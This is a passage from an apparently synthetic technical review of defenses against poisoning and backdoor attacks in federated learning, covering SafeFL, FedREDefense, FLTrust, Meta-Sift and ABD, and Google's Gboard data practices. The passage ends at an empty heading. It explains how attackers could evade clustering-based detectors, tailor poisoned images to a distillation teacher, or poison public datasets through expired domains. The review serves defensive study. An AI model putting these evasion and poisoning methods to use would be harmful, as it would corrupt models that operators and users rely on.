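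When 30% of clients are malicious, a server that accepts every client classifies 70% of them correctly, so FLTrust's result under the adaptive attack is no better than having no detector. This measure is somewhat unfair to FLTrust because it doesn't reflect how FLTrust limits the influence of attackers it accepts. Even so, SafeFL produced better final models. Under the Scaling attack, the FLTrust model reached 62% accuracy on ordinary images and the backdoor worked 45% of the time. With SafeFL's clustering rule, the figures were 79% and 3%.

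SafeFL's lead over the best alternative was sometimes small. Under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, its clustering rule reached a final accuracy of 80%, compared with 79% for the best existing defense tested and 62% for FLTrust.

Dou and colleagues cite an earlier paper for the adaptive attack and don't say whether the attacker used the 100 examples. As with the Uppsala defense, attackers who take part from the start could make similar test data from the global models they receive and adjust their updates to pass.

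The clustering rule also detected three more advanced backdoor attacks, with 94% to 100% accuracy across the five datasets. The distilled examples were not designed to contain any trigger, and Dou and colleagues don't explain why these backdoors would raise the loss on those examples. Enlarged updates could explain the higher loss for the Scaling attack and DBA.

### Problems in the tables

The two error rates in the detection tables appear to be swapped. Dou and colleagues define a false positive as an honest client that the server rejects and a false negative as a malicious client that it accepts. With 30% malicious clients, the accuracy should then be

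accuracy = 1 − 0.7 × false positive rate − 0.3 × false negative rate

In one test on STL-10, FLDetector, an existing defense, is listed with a false positive rate of 1.00, a false negative rate of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0.70. Under the paper's definitions, these rates mean the server rejected every client, which would make the accuracy 0.30. If the labels of the two rates are swapped, the server accepted every client, and 0.70 is correct. The precision and recall figures in the appendix also fit only if "positive" means honest.

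The swap reverses one of the paper's conclusions. Dou and colleagues write that three existing defenses tended to reject honest clients under the Trim and DBA attack on CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of 27% to 45%. The accuracies imply that those defenses accepted 27% to 45% of the malicious clients.

The median rule's results have a more serious problem. Unless several losses are equal, the rule rejects half the clients in every round, as Dou and colleagues say. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, it must reject at least 20 honest ones, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%. The next table compares this ceiling with the reported results on CIFAR-10 under the Trim attack.

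| Malicious clients | Highest possible accuracy (%) | Reported accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 94 |
| 10% | 60 | 94 |
| 20% | 70 | 94 |
| 30% | 80 | 90 |
| 40% | 90 | 97 |

Across all five datasets and six main attacks, the reported accuracy is between 87% and 100%, above the 80% ceiling. Correcting the swapped labels does not resolve the discrepancy, because the correction implies that the median rule rejected 13% of honest clients under the Trim attack on CIFAR-10, when it had to reject at least 29%.

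The early rounds, when the server uses clustering, can't explain the gap either. They make up less than 2% of training on CIFAR-10, so even perfect detection there would raise the ceiling only from 80% to about 80.3%. The researchers may instead have classified each client once, by how often the server rejected it over the whole run. This could produce high figures when there are attackers, because the server would accept a typical honest client in most rounds. But it would not explain 94% with no attackers, when an average client fails half the tests. It also contradicts the paper, which describes scoring each round separately and averaging the results.

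Neither the main text nor the appendix resolves the discrepancy. The experiments may have used a different rule from the one described. The clustering rule has no such upper limit, so its results are possible, but they come from the same set of experiments.

Some of the figures also look copied. In the test with different numbers of clients, both SafeFL rows for the Scaling attack are identical to those in the test with different shares of attackers, and 44 of the 45 figures for one mixed attack match those for the other.

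### How sensitive the method is

Detection improved with more saved models, up to about 25, and with more artificial examples. Under the Trim and DBA attack, increasing the number of artificial examples from 10 to 150 raised the clustering rule's accuracy from 72% to 98%.

Detection accuracy also depended on the clustering algorithm. SafeFL uses K-means to cluster the early models and mean-shift to cluster the losses. When Dou and colleagues used DBSCAN for the losses instead, detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 70% and 87%, depending on the attack. An operator can't easily find the best algorithm in advance, because in a real deployment they don't know which clients are malicious.

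The clustering rule remained accurate with non-IID clients. When each client held only three of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the rule classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly. Another test varied a parameter q that controls how much the clients differ, and accuracy stayed at 92% or above. The paper is inconsistent about which values of q make clients differ more. By its definition, q = 0.1 gives clients the same mix of ten classes, but a later passage describes that setting as extreme heterogeneity.

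### Is the largest early cluster honest?

SafeFL relies on most clients being honest in the early rounds and on honest clients' models resembling one another. If both hold, the largest cluster should come mainly from honest clients. Attackers who behave well at first do not harm the distilled data, so SafeFL is most vulnerable to attackers who are active from the beginning.

Attackers can control the average even when most clients are honest, if the honest clients fall into several clusters. Suppose 70 honest clients form clusters of 25, 25 and 20, while 30 attackers send nearly identical updates and so form the largest cluster. The server then averages only the attackers' models. In the one-parameter example, if attackers pull the early model to 3 instead of 6, the server distils the data point 4 instead of 8. An honest model near 8 would then have a higher loss than a malicious one near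 4.

The number of clusters therefore matters, but Dou and colleagues don't report it, nor do they report how many attackers were in the largest cluster in the early rounds. The attackers were active from the start, so the good results suggest that the premise held in those tests. The tests don't show how different honest clients can be before the premise fails.

Even without attackers, keeping only the largest cluster can exclude a minority of users, such as Welsh speakers, from the early averages and so from the distilled data. Starting from a model trained on varied public text would reduce this risk, but the clustering would still favour the most common kind of user.

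### Use with phones

SafeFL doesn't need the same phones to return, because the server saves only global models and judges each update separately. Testing also takes little computation, since checking 1,000 models on 100 examples requires 100,000 predictions. Making the dataset for CIFAR-10 takes 5,000 repetitions of 15 training steps on 100 images, or 7.5 million single-image training computations, but the server does this only once.

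Dou and colleagues report that SafeFL needs 13.7 gigabytes of extra storage on CIFAR-10. The saved models can't account for this, because ResNet-20, the network they use, normally has about 270,000 parameters. At that size, 25 saved copies should take less than 30 megabytes.

When each round has few clients, attackers can make up half or more of them by chance. If 30% of a large population is malicious and the server selects 20 clients, this happens in about 5% of rounds. Over the 24 rounds of updates that produce 25 saved models, the chance of at least one such round is about 70%. One bad round might do little damage, and a phone app would normally have far fewer attackers and more clients per round. With 1% attackers and 1,000 phones per round, a malicious majority is practically impossible, and differences between honest users are the greater danger.

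The clustering rule still reached 92% to 100% detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the server selected only 20 of 100 clients per round, the smallest selection tested, which is reassuring about small rounds. But each client still took part about once every five rounds, so the same 100 datasets shaped both the early trajectory and the later updates. On phones, the server would distil its examples from one set of users and mostly test updates from others. All five datasets consist of images, so the experiments don't show whether the method would work for a keyboard.

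Pi and colleagues argue that distilling data from global models protects privacy because these models mix information from all clients. Their method never needs an individual update, so it could work with secure aggregation. SafeFL lacks this advantage because its server must cluster individual models in the early rounds and test them in later rounds.

Dou and colleagues acknowledge that saving several global models may expose clients' data, and suggest that clients add noise for differential privacy. With no attackers, the highest noise level lowered the clustering rule's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84% to 69%. They give no value of ε, so it is unclear how much privacy the noise provides.

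### FedREDefense: distilling each client's update

Trajectory matching can also test whether a client trained at all, as in *FedREDefense* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024). For each client, the server tries to find about ten artificial examples that would turn the current global model into the one the client returned. It usually succeeds if the client trained its model, but if an attacker wrote the update directly, there may be no small dataset that produces it.

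The server measures the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the reconstructed and actual updates, divided by the squared length of the actual update. If the actual update is (3, 4) and the best reconstruction is (1, 0), the error is (4 + 16)/25 = 0.8. Honest clients usually had errors below 0.3, while malicious ones had errors between 0.7 and 1. The server permanently removes any client whose error exceeds 0.6.

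FedREDefense doesn't need trusted data or an honest majority, because it evaluates each update separately. Xie and colleagues tested it with 100 clients, 28 of them malicious, using seven attacks and three image datasets. It correctly classified every client as malicious or benign in all 21 combinations, and did the same on CIFAR-10 with 72 malicious clients.

It can't detect attackers who train normally on wrong labels, since their updates come from real training. When malicious clients changed every label to the next class, final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53%, compared with 62% without an attack. Attackers who also enlarged their updates as far as they could without detection lowered accuracy to 47%. SafeFL can in principle catch such clients because it tests what their models have learned, and its clustering rule classified every client correctly in a test with wrong labels.

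The two papers report different results for FedREDefense. Xie and colleagues report 100% detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the Scaling attack and DBA, while Dou and colleagues report 87% and 75%. Dou and colleagues also found that it wrongly rejected 22% of clients when there were no attackers. The setups differed, and a threshold chosen for one may not suit the other. Minghong Fang co-wrote both papers, but the later one does not discuss the discrepancy in results.

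FedREDefense is less suitable for phones than SafeFL. Its server saves each client's artificial examples and improves them when the client returns, which makes later tests faster. Most phones take part only once, so the server would have to run the slow first optimisation for almost every update. The privacy risk is also greater, because each set of examples comes from one person's update instead of an average over many people.

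## When the trusted data is itself poisoned

An early attack can corrupt SafeFL's test examples, and data from staff or the web can be corrupt too. Cao and colleagues warn that insiders may poison FLTrust's root data and that root data taken from the internet may already be poisoned. Having employees make the data removes the internet risk but leaves the insider risk. For future work, Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the root dataset into subsets by level of trust and giving the more trusted subsets more influence.

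### Six wrong labels in a hundred

A simplified calculation illustrates how little poison a small root dataset can absorb. Suppose it has ten images of each digit, and the model has one output per digit. If the model gives a picture of a 7 a probability p of being a 7, training on it with the right label pushes the "7" output up by 1 − p. Training on it with a wrong label pushes that output down by p. If an insider relabels k of the ten 7s as "1", the total push is

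(10 − k)(1 − p) − kp = 10(1 − p) − k

At p = 0.5, relabelling six images gives −1. The wrong labels are now the majority, and the reference update makes the model worse at recognising 7s. Fewer wrong labels are enough to harm a better model, because the correct labels change it only slightly. At p = 0.9, relabelling two images is enough.

The table shows how six wrong labels change FLTrust's trust scores in this example. Honest clients push all ten outputs up equally. Attackers do the same, except that they push the "7" output down. The last column is the average push on the "7" output when 20 of 100 clients are attackers, counting each client's push as +1 or −1.

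| Root dataset | Honest client's trust score | Attacker's trust score | Average push on "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Six wrong labels, p = 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Six wrong labels, p = 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.07 |

Plain averaging would give 0.60, so in both poisoned cases the defense makes the result worse. These figures are only a rough guide, because the example ignores each image's effect on the other outputs and a real model has far more parameters.

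Defenses that test client models have the same problem. On this poisoned set, a perfect model matches 94 of the 100 labels, while a model that classifies every 7 as a 1 matches 96. Scoring each model by its worst class, as FLShield does, would make the error larger, since the perfect model matches only four of the labels on the ten 7s.

### Tests of slightly poisoned sets

Direct tests of a poisoned root dataset in federated learning are hard to find. Cao et al. and Mouri et al. tested skewed root datasets, but all the examples in them were genuine and correctly labelled.

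The closest evidence comes from outside federated learning. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) added poisoned examples to the clean sets that five other defenses rely on. The five were a frequency detector, which checks for poisoned images; MNTD, which checks models for backdoors; Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, which remove backdoors; and MW-Net, which uses a clean set to weight each training example.

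| Defense | What the figures measure | No defense or guessing (%) | Clean set (%) | Poisoned examples in the set | Poisoned set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Poisoned images caught | 50 | 99.95 | 1 of 100 | 3.11 |
| MNTD | Detection score (AUC) | 50 | 99.92 | 10 of 1,000 | 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse | How often the backdoor works | 97.4 | 18.83 | 30 of 1,000 | 62.67 |
| I-BAU | How often the backdoor works | 97.4 | 12.58 | 8 of 1,000 | 81.82 |
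| MW-Net | Accuracy | 69.99 | 91.18 | 20 of 100 | 81.84 |

A single poisoned image in the trusted set made the frequency detector much worse than guessing. Neural Cleanse and I-BAU reconstruct a likely trigger, add it to clean examples and retrain the model to ignore it. If the trusted set contains poisoned examples, retraining on them teaches the model to respond to the trigger instead.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that all five defenses deteriorate dramatically with less than 1% poison, but only the figure for I-BAU comes from a poison share below 1%. MW-Net lost nine points of accuracy with 20% wrong labels and was still much better than no defense. This result is probably the best guide to how FLTrust would perform, since both methods use a small trusted set to weight material from untrusted sources. However, the wrong labels in the MW-Net test were random, so there would be about two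 per class across ten classes. An insider could put them all in the same class.

### Students of backdoored teachers

Making test data from the global model is also risky, because that model may already contain a backdoor. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied a related problem in knowledge distillation, where a student model learns to copy a teacher model's outputs. They trained ten teachers on CIFAR-10, each with a different backdoor, and distilled students from them in four ways.

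One method used 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, and the backdoors did not transfer. The other three used no original training data. ZSKT and CMI use the teacher model to generate images, while the third cuts patches from a single large photograph. Each of these three transferred between three and eight of the ten backdoors, with success rates above 90%.

Hong and colleagues propose two causes. The first is bad synthetic inputs. ZSKT's generator is trained to produce images on which the teacher and student disagree, because those are the most useful for training the student. A new student has no backdoor, so it disagrees strongly with the teacher about any image that contains the trigger. For example, if there are two classes and the teacher gives a triggered frog a 0.99 probability of being an airplane while the student gives it 0.01, their disagreement, measured by KL divergence, is about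 4.5. It would be zero for an image on which they agree. The generator may therefore produce something like the trigger even though it was never given one. The paper's mathematical argument shows only that this can happen, not how often it does.

The second cause is bad labels from the teacher. Some backdoors transferred almost perfectly even though the photo patches contained no triggers and the teacher had no part in making them. The teacher labels each patch with a probability for every class, and the backdoor can affect these probabilities. For example, a patch that resembles the trigger may get a higher probability for the attacker's target class. The same teachers' labels were harmless on clean CIFAR-10 images, so bad labels seem to do damage only when the inputs are unusual.

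### A remedy that needs no clean data

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ABD, has two steps. In the first, the server copies the teacher and shuffles the channels, or internal signals, in the copy's last few layers. Shuffling usually changes the label for an ordinary frog, because recognising one depends on many channels, but a backdoor depends on only a few and often still works. ABD therefore treats an image as suspicious if the original and shuffled teachers give it the same label. It then steers the generator away from such images or, with ready-made patches, gives the suspicious ones less weight.

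In the second step, late in training, ABD searches for one small pattern that changes the student's answers as much as possible when added to many images. It then trains the student to ignore that pattern.

The table shows results for ZSKT with six of the ten backdoors.

| Trigger | Backdoor works, ZSKT (%) | Backdoor works, ZSKT with ABD (%) | Backdoor works, clean images (%) | Accuracy, ZSKT (%) | Accuracy, ZSKT with ABD (%) |
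|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in the corner | 96.9 | 0.7 | 4.3 | 71.9 | 68.3 |
| Small Trojan square | 96.8 | 33.3 | 1.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 |
| Trojan watermark | 93.9 | 22.5 | 11.1 | 82.7 | 78.2 |
| Blended image | 74.4 | 23.1 | 4.3 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| Large Trojan square | 57.2 | 9.3 | 17.8 | 80.5 | 75.2 |
| Faint wave pattern | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 72.2 |

Triggers spread thinly over the whole image, like the wave pattern, mostly failed to transfer even without ABD. Across all ten backdoors, ABD lowered accuracy by 3 to 11 points. The drop was larger with photo patches and the watermark trigger, where ABD cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 22% but lowered accuracy from 82% to 62%.

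Neither step is reliable alone. With an unselected shuffle, the first step left the watermark backdoor working 57% of the time, and the second step alone left it working 44% of the time. ABD therefore checks whether a shuffle separates out a group of suspicious images, and tries another shuffle if it doesn't.

### From training a student to scoring clients

These results apply most directly to a server that trains on generated data. DENSE is the closest case because its generator is also trained to produce disagreement and its global model learns to copy the clients' models. A backdoor in one of those models could pass to the global model, although averaging with honest clients' models should weaken it.

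The Uppsala defense and SafeFL use their artificial data only to score client models, which Hong and colleagues did not test. No model trains on the samples, so they cannot introduce a backdoor directly, but they could make the server favor clients that preserve one.

The Uppsala generator looks for inputs that the global model confidently assigns to a requested class. Neural Cleanse finds triggers in a similar way, by searching for a pattern that strongly activates one class. So if the global model has a backdoor with the target "bird", the generator may put something like the trigger in its "bird" samples. Suppose the global model classifies five of ten "bird" samples as birds only because of that pattern. An honest client whose training has weakened the backdoor may get those five wrong, while an attacker who has strengthened it gets all ten right. The Uppsala defense's poor results against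 backdoors are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it.

SafeFL is exposed only to backdoors from the early rounds. Either server could look for suspicious samples with a shuffled copy of the global model, since this test needs no clean data. The server would still have to decide how to handle a class in which most samples looked suspicious.

### A clean teacher with poisoned images

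Distilling from a clean teacher is still unsafe if someone has poisoned the images. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker takes photos of deer and changes their pixels slightly until the clean teacher labels them "frog". The attacker then adds a small white square to each photo and keeps the ones the teacher still labels "frog". A student trained on these photos learns to associate the square with frogs, although the square does not affect the teacher's predictions.

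Ma and colleagues tested the student models on ordinary deer photos with only the square added. With one common way of changing the pixels, the students classified 99% of these photos as frogs, compared with 4% for students trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary photos did not fall. The main experiments used as many poisoned images as there were deer photos. When the attacker replaced only 10% of the deer photos, or about 1% of a balanced ten-class dataset, the backdoor still worked about 75% of the time.

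Relabelling images with a clean teacher does stop simpler attacks. When the attacker only added the square and a false label, and the student learned only from the teacher's outputs, the backdoor almost never worked. The tailored attack succeeds because the teacher gives the false label. Some ways of changing the pixels were much less effective. One worked at most 13% of the time, probably because the student learned to rely on the pixel changes instead of the square.

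A server that retrains the global model on images from elsewhere could train a backdoor into it. DART uses the global model as the teacher, and CLIP-Fed uses CLIP. An attacker can obtain either teacher, because every client receives the global model and CLIP is public. The attacker could then tailor images to that teacher and publish them where the operator might collect them. If the server only tests client models on public images, the global model would not learn the backdoor this way.

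### Tampering with public datasets

Attackers can change some public datasets without breaking into the publisher's computers. Large image collections often consist of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures from the original sites. If a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M in this way, or roughly 40,000 or 70,000 images respectively.

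The risk to a small trusted set depends on how the operator chooses the images. If an attacker controls 0.01% of a collection, a random sample of 100 images has a 1% chance of including any of the attacker's, and a sample of 900 has a 9% chance. But operators want particular classes, and an attacker can control a much larger share of a single class. Suppose a collection has 2,000 pictures of a rare frog, and 1,200 of them were hosted on a site whose domain has expired. An attacker who bought that domain would control most of the class, and an operator who sampled ten of the frog pictures would get about six of the attacker's.

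Poison can also enter through open repositories, where anyone can upload data, and through companies that sell data from sources they have not checked. A dataset that users download as a single file is safer from later tampering, because the publisher can post a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. However, a hash cannot reveal poison that was already in the file when the publisher computed the hash.

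### Inspection by hand

Manual inspection is an obvious safeguard because a person can look through a hundred examples in a few minutes. Zeng and colleagues tested it with 48 professional inspectors from three data-labelling companies. They made 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, poisoned 10% of each set with a different attack, and gave each set to three inspectors.

| What the attacker changed | Poisoned images missed (%) |
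|---|---|
| Labels only | 8.3 |
| Labels and images | 10.8 |
| Images only | More than 86 |

In the example of the 7s, inspection at these rates would remove most of the wrong labels, leaving an average of about half an image out of the six. If the attacker changed only the pixels, about five of the six would remain. Random guessing would have missed around 90% of such images, so the inspectors did hardly better than chance. They also rejected about 9% of clean images.

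CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues note that people might do better or worse with other images. The test also doesn't show how well people would spot text written to mislead a keyboard model.

### Sifting out a clean subset

Meta-Sift, a method by Zeng and colleagues, selects a small clean set from a large poisoned one. It assumes that poisoned examples differ enough from clean ones that a model trained only on clean data has a high loss on them. Meta-Sift therefore looks for the split of the dataset where a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other.

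Trying every split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift trains a small network that gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. A separate model learns from the examples in proportion to their weights, while the network adjusts the weights to raise that model's loss on the examples it has given low weights. Meta-Sift repeats this five times, randomly cropping, rotating and blurring the images, and averages the weights. It then keeps the examples with the highest average weight in each class.

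Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to choose 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 under 12 attacks, and none of the chosen images was poisoned. Existing automatic methods often did worse than choosing at random. On traffic signs with a simple backdoor, I-BAU reduced the backdoor's success rate to 11% with a sifted set and 13% with a known clean set. With a random sample of the poisoned data, the rate was 97%. Two attacks designed to fool Meta-Sift also failed to get a poisoned image into the selection.

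Meta-Sift assumes that fewer than half of the examples in each class are poisoned. If attackers supplied most of the images labeled "frog", it could select the poisoned images and reject the clean ones. It also needs a much larger pool than the set it produces. In tests on traffic signs, it was reliable against one subtle attack only when it selected no more than about 5% of the pool. At that rate, a root dataset of 100 examples requires a pool of 2,000. An operator probably couldn't get that many from its own staff. It could get them from a public collection or from volunteers, but a high share of the volunteers may be attackers.

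Sifting may also make the trusted data less representative. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Meta-Sift favors consistent examples, which would explain why its sets sometimes worked better than randomly chosen clean ones. But this could exclude a clean Welsh message from a mostly English pool, because a model trained on the other messages would have a high loss on it, just as it would on a poisoned one. The operator could sift each language separately if it knew which groups to separate.

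### Learning from confirmed poison

Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, starts with examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. For each remaining example, it weights every confirmed example by e^(τs), where s is the similarity between the two and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the remaining example if confirmed poisons make up at least half of the total weight.

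Suppose there are 20 clean examples and 2 poisoned ones, and τ = 5. A suspect image has a similarity of 0.8 to each poisoned example and 0.2 to each clean one. The poisoned examples' total weight is 2e⁴ ≈ 109 and the clean ones' is 20e¹ ≈ 54, so the poisoned share is 67% and SAGE removes the image. If the similarity to the poisoned examples were 0.5, their share would be 31% and SAGE would keep the image.

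With 22 confirmed examples, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, on average, against three attacks that each aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. It removed 770 to 995 images in total, so between a third and a half of those removed were clean. It was less successful against four backdoor attacks, which still worked 13% to 46% of the time afterwards. SAGE wrongly removed about 200 clean images when the confirmed clean examples included equal numbers from each class, and 1,500 or more when they were chosen without regard to class.

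Han and colleagues also tested Meta-Sift by discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest, which removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones. This is consistent with the earlier results, because Meta-Sift is designed to find some clean images, not every poisoned one. Meta-Sift is the more natural choice for a server that needs only a small trusted set. SAGE requires at least one known attack, so it would be most useful after an incident, when investigators have already identified some of the poisoned data.

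### Records, independent sources and layers of trust

Ma and colleagues call for protecting the provenance of distillation data (the record of where it came from), but they don't test a way to do it. An operator could record who supplied each example, who labelled it and a hash of the file. This record would reveal later changes, and if one supplier turned out to be dishonest, the operator could remove everything that supplier had sent. It would not show whether an example was clean when it arrived.

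Comparing independent sources can expose poison before an incident. In DTrust, Ongun and colleagues already do this to some extent by checking clients' samples against outside security records. A server could also compute separate reference updates from staff data, public data and data retained from earlier training. If these updates pushed the "7" output by +5, +4 and −1 respectively, the median would be +4, and staff would know to examine the retained data because its update disagreed with the other two.

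If three sources each have a 5% chance of being poisoned, independently of one another, the chance that at least two are poisoned is only 0.7%. But sources may not be independent. STL-10's photos come from ImageNet, so poison in ImageNet could also reach STL-10. Sources can also disagree when none is poisoned, as handwritten letters and a computer font might. A server that automatically rejected whichever source disagreed with the others could therefore discard its only examples of a minority group.

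Cao and colleagues' subsets with different levels of trust could limit the damage from a weaker source while still using its variety. As well as weighting the subsets, the server would have to rescale their updates to equal length, as FLTrust does with the clients' updates, because a large poisoned update can outweigh a clean one even with a smaller weight. In the example with p = 0.9, a clean subset pushes the "7" output by +1 and one with six wrong labels pushes it by −5. If the clean subset has a weight of 0.7 and the poisoned one 0.3, the result is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8.

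Rassou and Gonzalez use layers for a different purpose. They give each group of clients its own root dataset and assume that every set is clean. A poisoned set would directly affect only its own group's trust scores. But the central server does not check the groups' results against trusted data, so with ten equal groups, one corrupted group would supply a tenth of the global update. If a set had only ten examples, as in their smaller test, an insider could also replace all of them unnoticed.

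## Google's keyboard: what a production server holds

Google has published many accounts of how it trains Gboard, so the keyboard is a good example of what a real operator has on its servers. Besides public web text, Google has text that language models have selected or written to resemble what people type, and test results that phones send back. It uses these to train models and measure their quality. Using them to judge individual client updates would be new, and Google's privacy protections would make it difficult.

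### Text that resembles typing

Google first trains Gboard's language models on its servers with public text, and phones then continue the training on what their users type. The usual public text was C4, a collection of more than 360 million passages from web pages. Much of C4, such as railway timetables and product descriptions, is unlike anything people type on a phone.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, used PaLM 2, one of Google's large language models, to make more suitable text in three ways:

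- PaLM 2 judged whether people were likely to discuss each C4 passage's topic on their phones. The passages it kept made up 17% of the collection by size.
- It invented about 30 million conversations. Each prompt specified the writer's age and gender, the time, the day and the chat app, plus a recipient and a topic that PaLM 2 had suggested earlier.
- It rewrote a fifth of the selected passages as about 10 million chats.

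The invented conversations lacked variety. They contained only 79% of the 30,000 words in the keyboard model's vocabulary, while C4 contained 99.6%. Adding the rewritten passages to the conversations raised coverage to 99%.

Wu and colleagues trained the same small model on each collection and sent the resulting models to phones, which measured how often each one correctly predicted the user's next word. These measurements were taken before any phone had trained the models.

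| Text used for training | Accuracy in the US (%) | Accuracy in India (%) |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 11.82 | 4.41 |
| Selected C4 passages | 14.25 | 4.91 |
| Invented and rewritten chats | 13.08 | 4.01 |
| Selected passages and chats together | 14.52 | 5.25 |

The combined text improved accuracy over C4 by a relative 22.8% in the US and 19.0% in India. But in India, the chats alone did worse than ordinary web text. Wu and colleagues think the synthetic text may be less like Indian users' typing, and suggest naming the country in the prompts. If a server used these chats to judge updates to a model shared by both countries, honest updates from Indian phones might score badly.

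A gap remained in the US too. Accuracy there reached 17% only after further training on phones, which took about 600 rounds for the model that started from the combined text and 1,100 for the one that started from C4. To narrow the gap, Wu and colleagues filtered the text using a model that phones had trained with differential privacy. They kept mainly text to which this model assigned at least as high a probability as the server-trained model did. This left 19% of the text and raised US accuracy from 14.52% to 15.09%. The filtering did not weaken the privacy guarantee, but an attacker who had already influenced the phone-trained model could also influence which examples the server kept.

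Wu and colleagues mention server-side evaluation as a possible use for their text. They tested it only as training data.

### Correcting a test set with live results

*Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a synthetic test set for a feature that corrects users' writing. A language model added grammatical errors to clean synthetic sentences, and simple rules then added typing slips. The original sentence served as the correct answer. To check these answers, the researchers had the model correct its own grammatical errors and discarded the roughly 40% of examples where the result differed from the original.

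Google's older test set had not matched the results of live A/B tests, which give different models to different users and compare how people respond. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each test sentence a weight between 0.01 and 2:

w = 0.01 + 1.99 σ(a·S_f + b·S_p + c)

S_p measures how probable the sentence is under a model trained on public text, and S_f measures the same for that model after further training on phones. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers chose a, b and c so that weighted test scores best predicted the live results of ten models. The fitted values were 40.64, −30.44 and −1.59, so a sentence's weight rises with its probability under the phone-trained model and falls with its probability under the public model.

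Suppose a test has two sentences, weighted 1.8 and 0.2 because the first is more typical of what users write. A model that corrects only the first scores 90%, instead of the 50% it would score with equal weights.

Weighting reduced the prediction error by 21% on the ten models used to choose the values. It also reduced the average error on five other models, but the error varied so much that the improvement could be due to chance. The approach still offers a comparison with real users' behaviour, which most sources of trusted data lack, but it doesn't show whether the weighted test would catch a poisoned update.

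Xu and Zhang write in *Synthetic and federated* (July 2025) that developers can inspect synthetic text before using it, but cannot inspect users' messages. They also report that every production Gboard language model trained on user data now has a differential privacy guarantee. The strength of that guarantee varies. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), Google Research gives values of ε from 0.994 to 13.69 for more than 30 models. Under the basic definition of differential privacy, one person's data can change an outcome's probability by a factor of at most 2.7 at the lowest value and about 880,000 at the highest.

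### When the server's test disagrees with phones

Google has also worked with real user data on its servers. For next-word prediction, *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) reports that a federated model did better than one trained by traditional server-based data collection. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) adds that the two performed equally well on one offline measure and the federated model did better in live tests.

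The disagreement was larger for the software that listens for "Hey Google". *Production federated keyword spotting via distillation, filtering, and joint federated-centralized training* (Hard, Partridge and colleagues, 2022) combined two sources of recordings. If users had opted in, their phones stored short clips from moments when the assistant activated or nearly did. The server had recordings from vendors, audio from YouTube and utterances from logs. The opt-in the paper describes covers the clips on phones, not the logs.

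The server's recordings filled gaps in the phones' data, which had no clips from smart speakers and none of speech that was clearly not the keyword. While 400 phones completed one round, the server ran 500,000 training steps on its own data, then averaged the two resulting models. *Mixed Federated Learning* (Augenstein and Hard, 2022) describes several ways to combine server training with training on devices. RoFSL's server learning combines them in a similar way, but to defend against attackers.

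On the server's test recordings, models trained only on phones did worse than models trained only on the server, but they appeared to do better in live tests. Compared with the existing model, phone-trained models reduced a measure of false activations by about 7% to 11%, while the server-trained model changed it by between −1% and +11%. Joint training reduced it by 19% to 23%. The comparison is imperfect because Google stopped the server-trained model's trial early and ran the joint model's trial a month later.

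Hard and colleagues suspect that the offline test favored server-trained models because its recordings came from the same kinds of sources as those models' training data. A server that tested phones' updates on those recordings might have rejected updates that helped users.

The study also shows how an operator can get labels for private recordings. An app played 117 participants their own stored clips and asked whether each contained the keyword, which produced 11,908 labelled clips. Google used the answers to learn which signals on a phone reliably indicate the right label.

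### Secure aggregation hides the updates

None of these Google papers describes using the server's data to score client updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), two of whose four authors were Google researchers, states that federated applications in practice used only plain averaging to combine updates.

Secure aggregation makes scoring difficult, but Google has good reason to use it. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the training of Gboard's next-word model and recovered with high accuracy the words a user had typed, often in the right order. Adding noise on the phone did not stop the attack. According to *Federated Learning in Practice* by Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), Google has used secure aggregation to train Gboard language models, with a protocol that can handle thousands of phones per round. Google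 may not use it for every model, since Xu and Zhang describe a system in which users trust the server to add the noise.

With secure aggregation, the server can test the new global model but not an individual phone's update. In the four-phone example at the start, the server would learn that the updates add up to −8, but not that one of them was −14. If the new model did badly on trusted data, the server could only discard the whole round, including the three honest updates.

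That becomes wasteful in large rounds. If 0.01% of phones are malicious and each round has 1,000 phones, about 10% of rounds include at least one attacker. If 0.1% are malicious, 63% do. An operator could instead divide each round into ten groups of 100 phones and learn a separate sum for each. At 0.1%, only about 10% of the groups would include an attacker. This would weaken privacy, because each phone's update would be hidden among 100 updates instead of 1,000.

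### Testing on users' phones

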